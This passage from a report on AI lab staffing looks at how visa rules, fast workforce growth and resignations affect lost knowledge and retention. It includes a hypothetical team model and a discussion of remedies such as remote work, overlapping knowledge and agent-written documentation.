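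- John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He said that OpenAI had supported this work, as Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI Cofounder Quits to Join Rival Started by Other Defectors*, reports.
- Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He gave no specific reason for going, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), but he wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026).

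Jan Leike also cited safety as his reason for leaving OpenAI. Researchers who don't work on safety have left over similar concerns. Jacob Coxon, who had researched how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Two safety team leads at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported parts of his warning while still working there, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

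Pay, shares and disagreements over strategy seem to account for many more of the known departures than visas do. But the known departures may undercount visa cases, since people who resign in protest usually want publicity and someone with a visa problem may prefer to keep quiet while a lawyer tries to fix it. The published retention figures do not separate people who had to leave from those who chose to, so nobody outside the labs can say how many left because of visas.

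Rapid growth also makes experienced staff scarce. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering workforce has grown by about 152 per cent a year. At that rate it doubles about every nine months, so half the staff would have been there for less than nine months even if nobody ever left. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026), the investor Paul Kedrosky has also estimated a median tenure of nine months for the whole company. After three years at that rate, a company is 16 times its original size, and someone who has been there throughout is among the longest-serving 6 per cent. Three years is also when a science graduate's OPT runs out and a first H-1B usually needs renewing. Visa trouble can therefore affect people just as they become some of the few who remember how earlier work was done.

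### An illustrative team of twenty

A made-up team shows how a visa can both remove people and hold them. It has 20 members, and 15 per cent of them leave voluntarily each year, a rate between those implied for Anthropic and OpenAI. Six members hold temporary visas. Let v be a visa holder's yearly chance of leaving voluntarily and f the yearly chance of having to leave because of the visa. The expected number of original members after three years is

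14 × 0.85³ + 6 × [(1 − v)(1 − f)]³

| Assumptions for the six visa holders | v | f | Original members left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visa makes no difference | 15% | 0 | 12.3 |
| Some have to leave | 15% | 10% | 11.3 |
| Some have to leave, but the employer tie halves voluntary departures | 7.5% | 10% | 12.1 |
| Nobody has to leave, but the tie still halves voluntary departures | 7.5% | 0 | 13.3 |

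With both effects, the team keeps almost as many people as it would without visa restrictions. It would keep more than that if the risk of forced exit were below about 8 per cent a year. But the team loses different people. Of the 2.5 visa holders who leave in the third row, about 1.5 have to go, at a time that suits neither them nor the team. Those who stay because of the tie may be the ones with the fewest other offers.

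A 10 per cent yearly risk is plausible for some researchers and much too high for others. At the 20 per cent chance per entry used earlier, a graduate who enters three H-1B draws at wage Level II has a 26 per cent chance of losing all three. Spread over three years, that is nearly 10 per cent a year, though the whole risk falls at the end of OPT. An H-1B worker with an approved green card petition faces a much smaller risk.

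The last row resembles a long wait for a green card, when visa holders are fairly safe from removal but still find it hard to join a competitor.

### What employers do to limit the loss

Filing for a green card early reduces the risk of a forced exit. On an H-1B, it leaves time to correct a mistake or try another category before the six-year limit. It does not shorten the queue for someone born in India, and Hunt and Xie's results suggest that some workers will change jobs once they have the card. Early filing may therefore replace some forced departures with voluntary ones. Voluntary departures are easier to plan for, and a lab can try to prevent them with a better offer, which would not help someone whose visa has expired.

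Letting a researcher keep working for the lab from abroad preserves more knowledge than any handover, provided export rules and the lab's security policy let them see the work. *How international research teams respond to disruption in their mobility patterns* (2023) draws on interviews with teams that pandemic travel limits had cut off from their partners. One team had never met its partners in Ghana and had no existing relationships to rely on, so it replaced visits with online tools. Another widened its network of contacts. The interviews show that teams can adapt, but do not measure how much work they lost. A researcher who moves to Vancouver after years in the San Francisco office has an advantage over the team working with Ghana, because colleagues in San Francisco already know what to ask.

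Overlap means that at least two people know how each important piece of work was done. In the illustrative team, a member without a visa has a 39 per cent chance of leaving within three years. If two such members know why the team distrusts a particular test, the chance that both leave in that time is 15 per cent. This assumes that they leave independently. Two visa holders may not, because one rule change can affect both in the same week. The June order, for example, cut off all of Anthropic's foreign staff from its newest models. A team would therefore do better to pair a visa holder with a citizen or a permanent resident.

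The studies of deaths cannot show whether handovers work, because there were none. The visa study offers only indirect evidence. In it, people on routine tasks did not suffer when they lost a colleague, perhaps because others already knew the work or could look it up. Documentation is probably most valuable for unusual work, such as a new safety evaluation. The record should cover failed versions and known faults as well as the final scores.

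AI agents can produce such records quickly, but people still need time to read them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August, agents there were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. A departing researcher can have an agent write up three years of experiments in an afternoon, but still has to tell colleagues which pages matter. Anthropic has also been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, so there may be fewer people to learn the work before the person who knows it has to leave.
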